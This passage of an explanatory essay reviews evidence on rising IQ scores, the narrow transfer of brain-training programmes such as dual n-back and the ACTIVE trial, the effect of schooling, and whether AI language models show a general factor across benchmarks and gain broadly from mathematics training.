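The 2026 study of older adults in 22 countries, nearly all of them European, included far more people and also found no consistent weakening. Scores rose most for naming animals (4.0 points a decade), followed by recalling words immediately (3.2) and after a delay (2.3). Scores for everyday sums rose by only 0.9 points. Part of the improvement was associated with more years of education. When the researchers adjusted for age and education, the yearly gain in naming animals fell by about half and the gain in sums disappeared.

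The general factor in that study strengthened slightly overall, from 0.841 in 2005 to 0.850 in 2022 on the researchers' measure. It strengthened clearly in Hungary and Israel, weakened in Greece and Latvia, and varied erratically from one survey to the next. The researchers conclude that the gains happened independently of the general factor, though steady correlations can't establish that. The result is evidence against specialisation as a general explanation of rising scores, at least for older people. But the five short tasks cover mostly memory and fluency, so their common factor is narrower than the one from a full IQ test.

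### Small and mixed changes in recent decades

Even without specialisation, scores have risen for some abilities and fallen for others. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis of more than 3,000 score changes between 1909 and 2025, found trends ranging from a loss of 0.11 IQ points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability. It also found that changes in how the tests work had substantially influenced the results.

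The evidence on attention, which many people believe phones have ruined, is mixed. *No Age of Inattention* (Lesigang, Vetter and colleagues, 2026) compared Austrian adults tested between 2000 and 2004 with matched groups tested in 2025. Selective attention, the ability to pick out what matters among distractions, improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The ability to cope with conflicting information hardly changed. Sustained attention, the ability to stay alert during a long task, may have fallen by 0.27 standard deviations, equivalent to about four IQ points.

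The small gain in selective attention could be due to chance, since each group had only 220 to 325 people. The possible fall in sustained attention is harder to dismiss, but people made slightly fewer errors on most measures across the three tests. A large, general fall in attention would have shown up in these results.

The fall in fluid scores among German students was larger. Oberleiter and colleagues estimated it at 4.7 to 5.2 points a decade between 2012 and 2022, using a test in which students completed sequences of shapes. Most of the drop came between 2012 and 2018, when the test also moved from paper to computer. The researchers treat the fall as real because the test passed the invariance check. But the test could also have passed if the switch to computer made every question harder by the same amount, so the size of the loss is less certain than the estimate suggests.

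### Are the gains "hollow"?

Jensen called gains outside the general factor "hollow". He argued that IQ tests predict school and job performance almost entirely because they measure the general factor. Someone who scores higher on one subtest than their general ability would suggest does little better at school or work than others with the same general ability. If the Flynn effect consists of gains like that, it should bring little practical benefit. Practice effects make his argument persuasive, since people can raise their scores on Raven's matrices by taking the test twice, but this is unlikely to make them better engineers.

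Some economists dispute how much the general factor contributes to predicting success, as Dickens points out. A more basic problem is that Jensen's evidence compares people within one generation. If every adult in a country learned to read, reading ability would no longer predict who got the better jobs, but the country would have gained a great deal. In Dickens's model, the general factor predicts success so well partly because demanding schools and jobs select for certain skills and then train them, which gives those skills the highest g loadings. A generation can therefore gain something useful by improving at just one of these skills.

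Giangrande and colleagues reject the word "hollow," arguing that the general factor is a statistic and should not be equated with intelligence. They also agree with Flynn's comparison to iodine deficiency, fetal alcohol syndrome, exposure to cocaine before birth and traumatic brain injury. These all lower test scores, and nobody calls the losses hollow even though they don't follow the g loadings exactly.

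The comparison with brain injury shows that a change can matter without being larger on tests with higher loadings on the general factor, but it doesn't show that the Flynn effect matters. We know brain injuries are serious because people who have them struggle at work and at home, whatever their test scores. To judge the Flynn gains the same way, we need to know whether people have become better at anything besides the tests.

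Flynn at first doubted that higher scores meant higher intelligence. On a normal curve, the Dutch conscripts' gain of 20 points would raise the share scoring above 140 by the old standards from about 1 in 260 to 1 in 11. In his 1987 paper he argued that so many brilliant people should have produced an obvious cultural renaissance, and he saw no sign of one. He concluded that the tests measured something only weakly linked to intelligence. His later view, that people had gained particular habits of thought, fits the lack of a renaissance better than a rise in every ability would.

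Americans' lack of progress in reading and arithmetic also suggests that the gains were limited, but those subjects are poor measures of whether people got better at classifying things or reasoning from an imagined premise. Those skills should show up in work that uses them, such as programming or planning. Many more people do such work now than in 1900, but that may be because employers needed them and colleges trained them, not because their scores had risen first. Pietschnig and Voracek found that scores rose faster where economies grew faster, but the cause is similarly unclear. Growth could have raised scores, higher scores could have helped growth, or both.

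## Why training one mental skill rarely improves others

Flynn doubted that teaching children matrix puzzles would improve their mathematics, but trends in average scores couldn't show whether he was right. Training experiments can, and psychologists have run them for more than a century. People nearly always get much better at the task they practise and often a little better at similar tasks, but the benefit rarely extends to less similar ones.

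Psychologists call it near transfer when training on one task improves performance on similar tasks, and far transfer when it improves performance on dissimilar ones. In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala give the example of someone who studies algebra. Getting better at geometry as a result would be near transfer, while getting better at Chinese would be far transfer. Most cases are easy to classify. In its simplest form, the joint-improvement claim predicts far transfer.

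### Practice and shared elements

The basic experiment comes from *The influence of improvement in one mental function*, in which Woodworth and Thorndike (1901) tested six people on one task, trained them on another until they improved, and then repeated the original test. In a later paper in the series, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had people practise marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*, and tested them on other letters before and after.

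They concluded that practice on one task helped with another only where the two had identical elements, and that it could even make people worse at a similar task. Someone who practises marking words with *e* and *s* may learn to move quickly along a line of print, which would help with any letters, but may also learn what words with *e* and *s* tend to look like, which would help only with those letters.

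As a quicker check, the two psychologists also suggested seeing whether people who did well at one task also did well at the other. A correlation near zero would be evidence against transfer, but as Flynn's sprinters and high jumpers show, a strong correlation doesn't mean that training for one event improves the other.

A Carnegie Mellon student in the late 1970s became the best-known example of how narrow a practised skill can be. He spent about 230 hours repeating back lists of digits for psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson, and his limit rose from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to remember groups of digits as race times, so 3492 became a mile run in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. When the researchers gave him letters instead, his limit was about six. He would have earned full marks on the digit span subtest of an IQ test, but his memory for anything else seemed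 no better than before.

### Dual n-back

Many psychologists hoped that training working memory would be an exception. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while doing something with it, such as remembering one rule of a matrix puzzle while looking for the next. It correlates strongly with fluid ability, and one theory is that the same limit on how much a person can hold in mind restricts both. If training raised that limit, people should get better at reasoning problems they had never practised.

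The most famous training task is dual n-back. Every few seconds a square lights up somewhere on a screen while a voice reads out a letter. The person presses one key if the square is in the same place as it was *n* steps earlier, and another if the letter is the same as it was then. Here is a short run with *n* set to 2.

| Step | Square | Letter | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | K | None |
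| 2 | Bottom right | T | None |
| 3 | Top left | R | Position key (matches step 1) |
| 4 | Middle right | T | Letter key (matches step 2) |
| 5 | Top left | R | Both keys (match step 3) |

At every step the person has to add a new square and letter to memory, drop the oldest ones and keep the rest in order. After a round with few mistakes *n* goes up by one, and after a round with many it goes down, so the task stays difficult however good they get.

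In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues had young adults do this task for about 25 minutes a day, for up to 19 days. Their scores on a test of fluid ability rose more than those of people who had not trained, and the longer they had trained, the more they gained. The researchers stressed that the trained task was entirely different from the intelligence test. If they were right, at most about eight hours of practice had produced far transfer to the ability that psychologists had thought hardest to improve.

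Others soon tried to repeat the result. Thomas Redick and colleagues (2013) gave young adults 17 ability tests and then assigned them to one of three groups. One did 20 sessions of dual n-back, another did 20 sessions of a visual search task that also got harder as they improved, and the third did no training. Both trained groups got better at their own task, but neither improved more than the other groups on the ability tests. *Failure of working memory training to enhance cognition or intelligence* (2013) also used 20 sessions of dual n-back and a wide range of tests, and found no improvement in cognition or intelligence from the training.

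### How a useless programme can seem to work

People usually score higher when they take an ability test again. In a 2007 meta-analysis, John Hausknecht and colleagues found an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or four IQ points, and a larger gain when people also received coaching. In another meta-analysis from that year, Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues found that retesting raised scores most on the subtests with the lowest g loadings. As with the Flynn effect, this pattern doesn't rule out some general gain, but familiarity with the questions is a simpler explanation.

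A training study therefore needs a control group that takes the tests twice without the training. Researchers usually calculate the effect like this:

effect = (average gain of trained group − average gain of control group) ÷ standard deviation before training

If the trained group's average rises from 100 to 107 and the control group's from 100 to 104, training accounts for a difference of 3 points, or 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 standard deviations. Without the control group, the effect would look more than twice as large.

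But a passive control group, which does nothing between the tests, accounts only for the gain from retesting. People who have spent a month on exercises they believe make them cleverer may also try harder on the second test than people who have done nothing. Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues (2016) recruited one set of students with a flyer promising cognitive enhancement and another with a neutral flyer. After an hour of training, those who answered the first flyer improved by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, and the others did not. The study was small, and the two flyers may have attracted different kinds of people, but an hour of practice is very unlikely to raise intelligence that much. An active control group does something equally demanding, like Redick's visual search, so that both groups expect to improve.

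The published studies may also be unrepresentative. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues report in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019) that a typical experiment had only about 20 people in each group. With groups that small, the difference between their average gains varies by chance with a standard deviation of nearly five IQ points. Suppose 100 teams test a programme that does nothing. About 50 of them will find that the trained group gained more, by nearly four points on average. If the other 50 don't publish their results, anyone who reviews the published studies will conclude that the programme raises IQ by nearly four points.

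Small studies also often miss real but modest effects. Sala and colleagues calculate that a study would need about 175 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, and almost no studies had that many.

Adrian Owen and colleagues (2010) recruited 11,430 people through a BBC science programme to train online for six weeks. One group practised reasoning, planning and problem-solving, and another practised a mixture of memory, attention, visual and mathematical tasks like those in commercial brain-training games. The control group looked up answers to obscure questions. People improved at the tasks they practised but showed no meaningful benefit on other tests, even closely related ones. The main objection is that participants had to train for only ten minutes three times a week, or three hours in all, less than half as long as Jaeggi's most trained group.

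### What the meta-analyses found

In 2015 Jacky Au, Jaeggi and others pooled studies of n-back training in young adults and found an average gain in fluid ability of 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 IQ points, after a few hours of practice. But when other researchers reanalysed the data, the gain disappeared in studies with active control groups.

Sala and colleagues then conducted a second-order meta-analysis, which pools other meta-analyses. It covered 332 samples and 21,968 people, including children, younger adults and older adults. Besides working-memory training, the programmes included video games, music lessons, chess and exergames, which combine physical exercise with mental tasks. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

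| | All studies | Active control groups only | Corrected for selective publication | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near transfer, working-memory training | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer, working-memory training | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Far transfer, all programmes | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Only near transfer remains after both corrections. It was larger in children without learning disabilities (0.49 after both corrections) than in adults (0.14), which Sala and colleagues attributed to children learning faster.

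To correct for selective publication, they mainly looked at whether small studies reported bigger effects than large ones, as you would expect if small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. They then extended that trend to estimate the effect in a hypothetical study so large that chance played no part. Where this gave no clear evidence of an effect, they generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero. That rule favours their conclusion, but it makes little difference. When they pooled all 134 samples with active control groups without this correction, the average far-transfer effect was 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. Even the top of that range is about one IQ point.

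Redick's study compared people trained on dual n-back with an active control group trained on visual search and a third group that did nothing. Neither trained group outperformed the untrained one. The third group was needed because if visual search improved reasoning as much as dual n-back did, the two trained groups would score the same and the benefit would be hidden.

A more serious objection is that the averages may hide a few programmes that work. A 2019 paper by 48 researchers in the field assumes that different kinds of training will have different effects. Gobet and Sala reply that chance produces more variety than people expect, and they borrow an example from a textbook on meta-analysis. It describes 30 computer-generated studies of job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, each with about 40 people and a true correlation of 0.33. The results ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and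 the link seemed to be stronger in large organisations, although the computer had assigned the organisations at random.

The far-transfer results for different programmes vary no more than chance would predict, so there is no sign that some work and others don't. But the evidence for some programmes is limited. In the second-order analysis, only three samples compared chess with an active control group, and only four made that comparison for video games played by older people. The analysis could easily have missed a small benefit from either.

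Gobet and Sala wrote many of these meta-analyses, and the results depend partly on which studies they included and which corrections they applied. But other teams have reached similar conclusions, including one that reviewed 87 studies of working-memory training in 2016. Later meta-analyses of music lessons and exergames also found that far transfer was close to zero when the control group did another activity.

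### How quickly the benefit fades

Older people seemed a promising exception, because training might restore abilities that they had lost. One 2019 meta-analysis of 27 studies did find a small gain in their fluid ability. A larger one, by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Working memory training does not enhance older adults' cognitive skills*, covered 43 studies and 2,140 people and measured gains at three distances from the training:

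- 0.88 standard deviations on the trained tasks
- 0.27 on other memory tasks
- 0.12 on everything else, such as reasoning, language and processing speed

With active control groups, the last figure fell to −0.01.

These gains carry over to other tests much less than the correlations between the tests would suggest. In Thomson's model, if practice strengthened every element behind the trained tasks equally, a reasoning test that correlated with them at 0.5 would gain half as much, or 0.44. Its actual gain was close to zero, so the training must have improved something that reasoning tests don't use.

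Even within memory, training helps more on tasks that resemble it. Cogmed, a commercial programme used in schools and clinics, has people spend five weeks recalling longer and longer sequences. In the version for preschoolers, a row of furry creatures appears one by one, and the child clicks on them in the same order. In *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019) pooled 50 studies of the programme. They found clear gains on memory tasks, though the gains were smaller when the task was less like the training. They found almost no gains in attention, intelligence, language or mathematics.

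So even near transfer may occur because people have learned ways of grouping items or pacing themselves that work on similar tasks, rather than because their memory has improved. The student with the race times did this on a larger scale. Sala and colleagues favour this explanation. They argue that working memory is involved in so much other thinking that an increase in its capacity should have improved reasoning and schoolwork as well.

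### ACTIVE: three kinds of training and a 20-year follow-up

ACTIVE, one of the largest trials of mental training in healthy older people, began in the United States in 1998. It randomly assigned 2,802 people aged 65 and over to memory, reasoning or speed training, or to a control group that received no training. The memory group learned techniques for remembering lists and stories, and the reasoning group learned to find the pattern in a series. The speed group practised a computer task in which they had to identify an object in the centre of the screen while locating another near the edge, with less and less time to look. Each programme had ten sessions of about an hour over five or six weeks.

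The table gives each group's gain over the control group immediately after training. The units are based on how much one person's scores vary between tests, so they aren't comparable with the standard deviations above.

| Training | Memory tests | Reasoning tests | Speed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Reasoning | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Speed | −0.01 | −0.03 | 1.46 |

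Each kind of training improved only the ability it targeted. The control group was passive, but the three trained groups had the same number of sessions and similar contact with instructors, so each also served as an active control for the other two. If expectation or extra effort had raised scores, each trained group should have improved on all three kinds of test.

George Rebok and colleagues, in *ACTIVE Ten-Year Effects on Cognition and Functioning*, found that some of these gains lasted ten years. People trained in reasoning or speed still had an advantage in that ability, but those trained in memory did not. All three trained groups also reported less decline than the control group in everyday activities such as managing money. This result is harder to interpret because people rated themselves and knew whether they had been trained.

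Driving records are more objective, but the evidence from them is mixed. *Evidence for Narrow Transfer after Short-Term Cognitive Training in Older Adults* notes that people who had trained in speed or reasoning caused fewer collisions over the next six years but were involved in more that were not their fault, with no overall benefit. Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019), two of whom had worked on ACTIVE, acknowledge in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* that training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or everyday functioning.

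The trial made headlines again in February 2026. For *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) linked 2,021 of the participants to their records in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Over 20 years, 48.7 per cent of the control group were diagnosed with dementia, compared with 44 to 45 per cent of each trained group. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

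The headlines were based on a smaller group. After 11 and 35 months, the researchers had offered "booster" sessions to a random selection of people who had completed at least eight of the ten original sessions. People who had speed training and were assigned to boosters had a hazard ratio of 0.75 relative to the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.59 to 0.95), meaning that at any given time they were 25 per cent less likely to receive a diagnosis. For speed training without boosters, the ratio was 1.01.

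The director of the US National Institutes of Health, which funded the study, said in NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) that "simple brain training" might keep people mentally healthy for years longer. The statistician Baptiste Leurent was much more sceptical in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*. He noted that people too ill to finish the original sessions could not be in a booster group, but similar people remained in the control group, which would make the boosters look more effective than they were. The researchers had also compared six subgroups with the control group without allowing for the number of comparisons, he said. If those comparisons were independent and training had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be about one in four.

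Coe and colleagues addressed the problem of unequal groups by looking only at people who had completed enough speed training to qualify for boosters. They compared those randomly assigned to boosters with those assigned to none and found a hazard ratio for dementia of 0.81. The confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 1.00, so the result is borderline. One author also owns stock in the company that sells the speed training. The finding is worth following up, but it is too weak to show that the training delays dementia.

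Even if a better trial confirmed that speed training delays dementia, that would not show that it raises general ability. Salthouse (2015) distinguishes training that slows mental decline from training that raises some scores but leaves the rate of decline unchanged. If someone scores 90 on a test, loses one point a year and is diagnosed when the score reaches 70, the diagnosis comes after 20 years. A lasting gain of five points would delay it by five years, and so would slowing the decline to 0.8 points a year. Only the slower decline would mean that training had affected ageing, and neither change would require a rise in general ability. Similarly, a drug that prevents strokes protects people's memory and reasoning, but nobody would say that it makes them more intelligent. In ACTIVE, speed training raised scores on speed tests but did not change memory or reasoning.

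### What a year of school does

Schooling is the strongest counterexample to the idea that mental training has only narrow effects. People with more education have higher IQs, but this alone is weak evidence that schooling raises IQ, because children who do well on tests also tend to stay at school longer. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that had used one of three methods to try to avoid this problem.

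| Method | IQ points per extra year of school |
|---|---|
| Compare people with different amounts of schooling, allowing for an earlier test score | 1.2 |
| Compare people just before and after a law raised the school-leaving age | 2.1 |
| Compare children born just before and after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

The last method works because two children born a few days apart can differ by a whole year of schooling. It gives the largest figure, perhaps because researchers tested these children while they were still at school, before any of the benefit could fade. By contrast, the studies that allowed for an earlier test score mostly tested adults. But all three methods show a gain, and the evidence is far better than for any brain-training programme.

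Multiplying these figures by 12 would not reliably estimate the effect of 12 years of school, because the early years may raise scores more or less than the later ones. But even two points a year could account for a sizeable part of the Flynn effect in countries where average schooling rose by several years.

Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) tested whether schooling raises general ability or particular skills. They studied 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 in the Scottish survey of 1947 and ten more tests at about 70. They compared three models, all of which allowed for the score at 11. In the first, schooling affected later scores only by raising the general factor, so each test should gain in proportion to its loading on that factor. In the second, schooling affected particular tests only directly. The third combined the two. The second model fitted best.

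The Louisville children's gains were also out of proportion to the loadings, and the two findings have similar limits. Nobody had assigned these Scots to stay at school or leave, so their later jobs and surroundings may have caused some of the differences. They were also a single group who went to school in the 1940s. But a 2014 study of teenagers in Massachusetts is consistent with this result. Some schools there raised their pupils' scores on the state mathematics test considerably, but had almost no effect on working memory, processing speed or fluid reasoning.

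Sala and colleagues argue that if years of schooling have only a modest effect on general ability, a few weeks of brain training can hardly do more. A school year of 180 days with five hours of lessons a day is 900 hours, more than a hundred times what Jaeggi's most trained group did. Schooling also doesn't depend on far transfer. Pupils practise reading, arithmetic, general knowledge and sorting things into categories, and an IQ test has questions on most of these, so their total score can rise without any one skill improving another.

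### Two versions of the joint-improvement claim

The evidence is against the idea that practising one mental task makes people better at unrelated ones. The best estimates of this effect, called far transfer, are at or near zero, even between working memory and reasoning, which correlate strongly. Anyone who wants to improve at several unrelated things has to practise each of them.

Some skills still have wide effects because many other tasks include them. A child who learns to read can then learn history and follow the instructions in a mathematics test. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of shared elements would predict this, and it suggests that the most useful skills to train are those that many other tasks require, which may not be the ones with the highest g loadings.

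The other version of the claim is that raising an underlying capacity would improve everything that depends on it. Training studies have hardly tested this, because it isn't clear that any of them raised such a capacity. If Sala and colleagues are right that memory training teaches people only how to do memory tasks, we can't infer from its failure to improve reasoning what a larger working memory would do. Better evidence would have to come from changes to the brain itself. Iodine deficiency in early life lowers scores on many kinds of test, so preventing it should raise many abilities together. The gains would come from removing a shared cause of poor performance, which practice on one task doesn't seem to do.

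## Whether AI models have a general factor, and whether their skills improve together

Psychologists have long asked whether people have a general factor of intelligence and whether their skills improve together, and researchers have begun to ask the same about AI models. They mostly study large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers test these models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. As with people, this pattern doesn't show that training in one subject improves the rest. But that question is easier to study in AI, because researchers can copy a model exactly and train only the copy.

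### Models as test-takers

To look for a general factor, researchers collect many models' scores on many benchmarks, as an IQ study collects people's scores on subtests, and calculate how closely the benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this for 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks from different categories correlated almost as closely (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79). The four UK Biobank tests that produced a clear general factor in people correlated at only 0.30 to 0.41.

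David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) did an early factor analysis of 591 AI models on 12 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that their general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, and that the benchmarks' average loading was 0.81. The best-fitting statistical model also had a second, narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Ilić and Gignac thought "achievement" a better word than "intelligence" because the benchmarks mostly resembled tests of crystallised ability.

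In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76.

They also gave ten models tests that psychologists use on people, including a version of Raven's matrices. Scores on the picture version hardly correlated with the models' average on standard benchmarks (0.09). With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence that the puzzles measure something separate. The models tended to do better when the puzzles were in text, while people solved 81 per cent of the picture puzzles and only about 44 per cent of the text ones. Changing the format of similar problems can therefore make them easier for people but harder for models, or the reverse.

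### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer used four benchmarks to examine how the general factor changed as developers changed their methods. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Number of models | Variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
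| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 most companies used the same method, training bigger models on more text, which improved all their skills together. Companies then began to specialise. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in the last period. Working this way helps more with hard mathematics than with recalling facts.

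The explanation is plausible, but each period contains only three to eight models. With four models, the first component's share would average about 60 per cent by chance, even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. The 64 per cent figure is therefore almost uninformative, and Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Comparing the two middle periods on five benchmarks is more informative. The share fell from 92 to 77 per cent, though each period had only seven models.

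The benchmarks had also become too easy. Once most models score above 90 per cent, the remaining differences are small and depend more on luck, which weakens correlations even if companies haven't specialised. The Vienna study of human test scores had a similar problem.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between skills. Once it was removed from the scores on the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. But we would expect about the same average even if no company had sacrificed one skill for another. The benchmarks had almost equal loadings, so removing the factor is much like subtracting each model's average score from each of its scores. Each model's five remaining numbers then add up to roughly zero, and five sets of numbers that always add up to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25.

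Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53). These pairs may be the AI counterpart of the broad abilities in human intelligence, though the analysis covered only 19 models.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

If one factor accounts for most of the differences, a single number should predict a model's scores fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

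score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

- *C* is the model's capability.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent.
- *a* is how steeply scores rise as capability passes that point.

A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (2025) has a capability of 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an *a* of 3, GPT-4 would score 23 per cent and GPT-5 would score 88 per cent. The method can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they did take.

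Unlike IQ, the scale doesn't reset its average for each generation, so it can show a rise. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. But like IQ, the scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one old benchmark. Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals on such an index, so equal steps needn't be equal gains in ability.

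The single number predicts scores well, accounting on average for 81 per cent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71 per cent on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues nevertheless say that one number can't fully describe a model, and some of its prediction errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this second dimension "Claudiness". A model high in it is strong at programming for its general level but weak at vision and mathematics.

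The capability score also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting one benchmark in half and entering the halves separately would count it twice, even though the models hadn't changed. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A model that was mediocre at those but excellent at something else would get a low score.

### What could produce the correlations

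The summary claim holds at least as well for AI models as for people, since one number captures most of the differences between models on the usual benchmarks. The single-cause claim needs more evidence, because an obvious alternative explanation is that later models are better at almost everything.

Suppose two skills are unrelated among models from the same year, but the average score on both rises from 20 points in the first year to 50 in the second and 80 in the third. If the standard deviation within each year is 10, the skills correlate at 0.86 across all three years. Similarly, vocabulary would correlate with shoe size if we tested children aged 5 to 15 together. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people only with others of their own age, but most analyses of AI benchmarks mix models of different ages. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* gives the same warning about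 benchmarks whose models were released years apart.

Krakauer tried to correct for this by removing the trend over time from each benchmark. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all the correlations stayed positive. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the general factor. However, the correction does not remove differences in size and cost, which can be large even between models released in the same month.

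Computing power, or compute, is the best candidate for a common cause. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose steadily with compute in three families of Meta's Llama models, each with its own training recipe. On average, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 units, more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The estimate is rough, since each family had only four models, but psychologists lack this kind of evidence because they can't make a larger copy of a person with the same upbringing.

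Nearly all these models share a basic design, the transformer, and learn from overlapping collections of internet text. The shared design can contribute to the correlations by making models respond alike to things that vary between them. If extra compute or better text helps a transformer with many subjects at once, the models that get more compute or better text will score higher in all those subjects. The similarities can't produce the correlations alone, because a feature that every model shares can't make some models score higher than others.

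This still doesn't show that there is a single capacity inside the model. More compute could strengthen thousands of separate skills at once, just as better nutrition could strengthen all of Thomson's separate elements. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *On the Measure of a Model* that researchers should measure how broadly and reliably a model performs, without assuming that a hidden quantity called intelligence explains its performance. That seems right for comparing models, but to forecast what a particular change will improve, we would still need to know how the skills are connected.

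### When a benchmark stops measuring the same thing

All of this assumes that benchmark scores measure what they appear to measure. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, tests whether models can fix real software faults. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. When a problem leaks into the training data, the benchmark becomes easier for later models at the same level of ability, so measurement invariance fails. Faulty checks have the opposite effect, because they limit the score that even a perfect programmer could get.

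Scores also depend on the setup, which includes the instructions, the software around the model, and how much computing it may use before answering. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Astra's score is therefore below or above Fable's depending on which setup Astra used.

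Both of Astra's scores are valid. The standard setup is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapted one comes closer to showing what Astra can do with suitable help. But a composite index needs one number for each model and benchmark, so whoever builds it has to choose between the two scores.

A sound benchmark can also fail to predict which models people prefer. Dhar and colleagues compared scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with results from LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that the models with the highest ARC-AGI scores weren't necessarily the ones people preferred. There is stronger evidence that IQ measures something useful, because it predicts school grades and job performance.

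### Training a model on mathematics

Most recent experiments on whether training one skill improves another use reinforcement learning. The model tries each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make successful attempts more likely. The main alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate worked solutions.

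Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other areas. To find out why, the researchers trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned through reinforcement learning, and others learned by imitating a larger model's solutions.

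How a model learned mathematics greatly affected its other skills. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average mathematics score from 27.7 to 53.8 per cent, its programming score from 29.7 to 40.6, and its average on four tests that need little reasoning from 45.7 to 53.2. A copy trained to imitate step-by-step solutions reached 49.8 in mathematics, but fell to 21.9 in programming and 21.1 on the four tests.

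In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with reinforcement learning on 48,000 problems from the same collection, then repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B. The table gives some of the results in per cent.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
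| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

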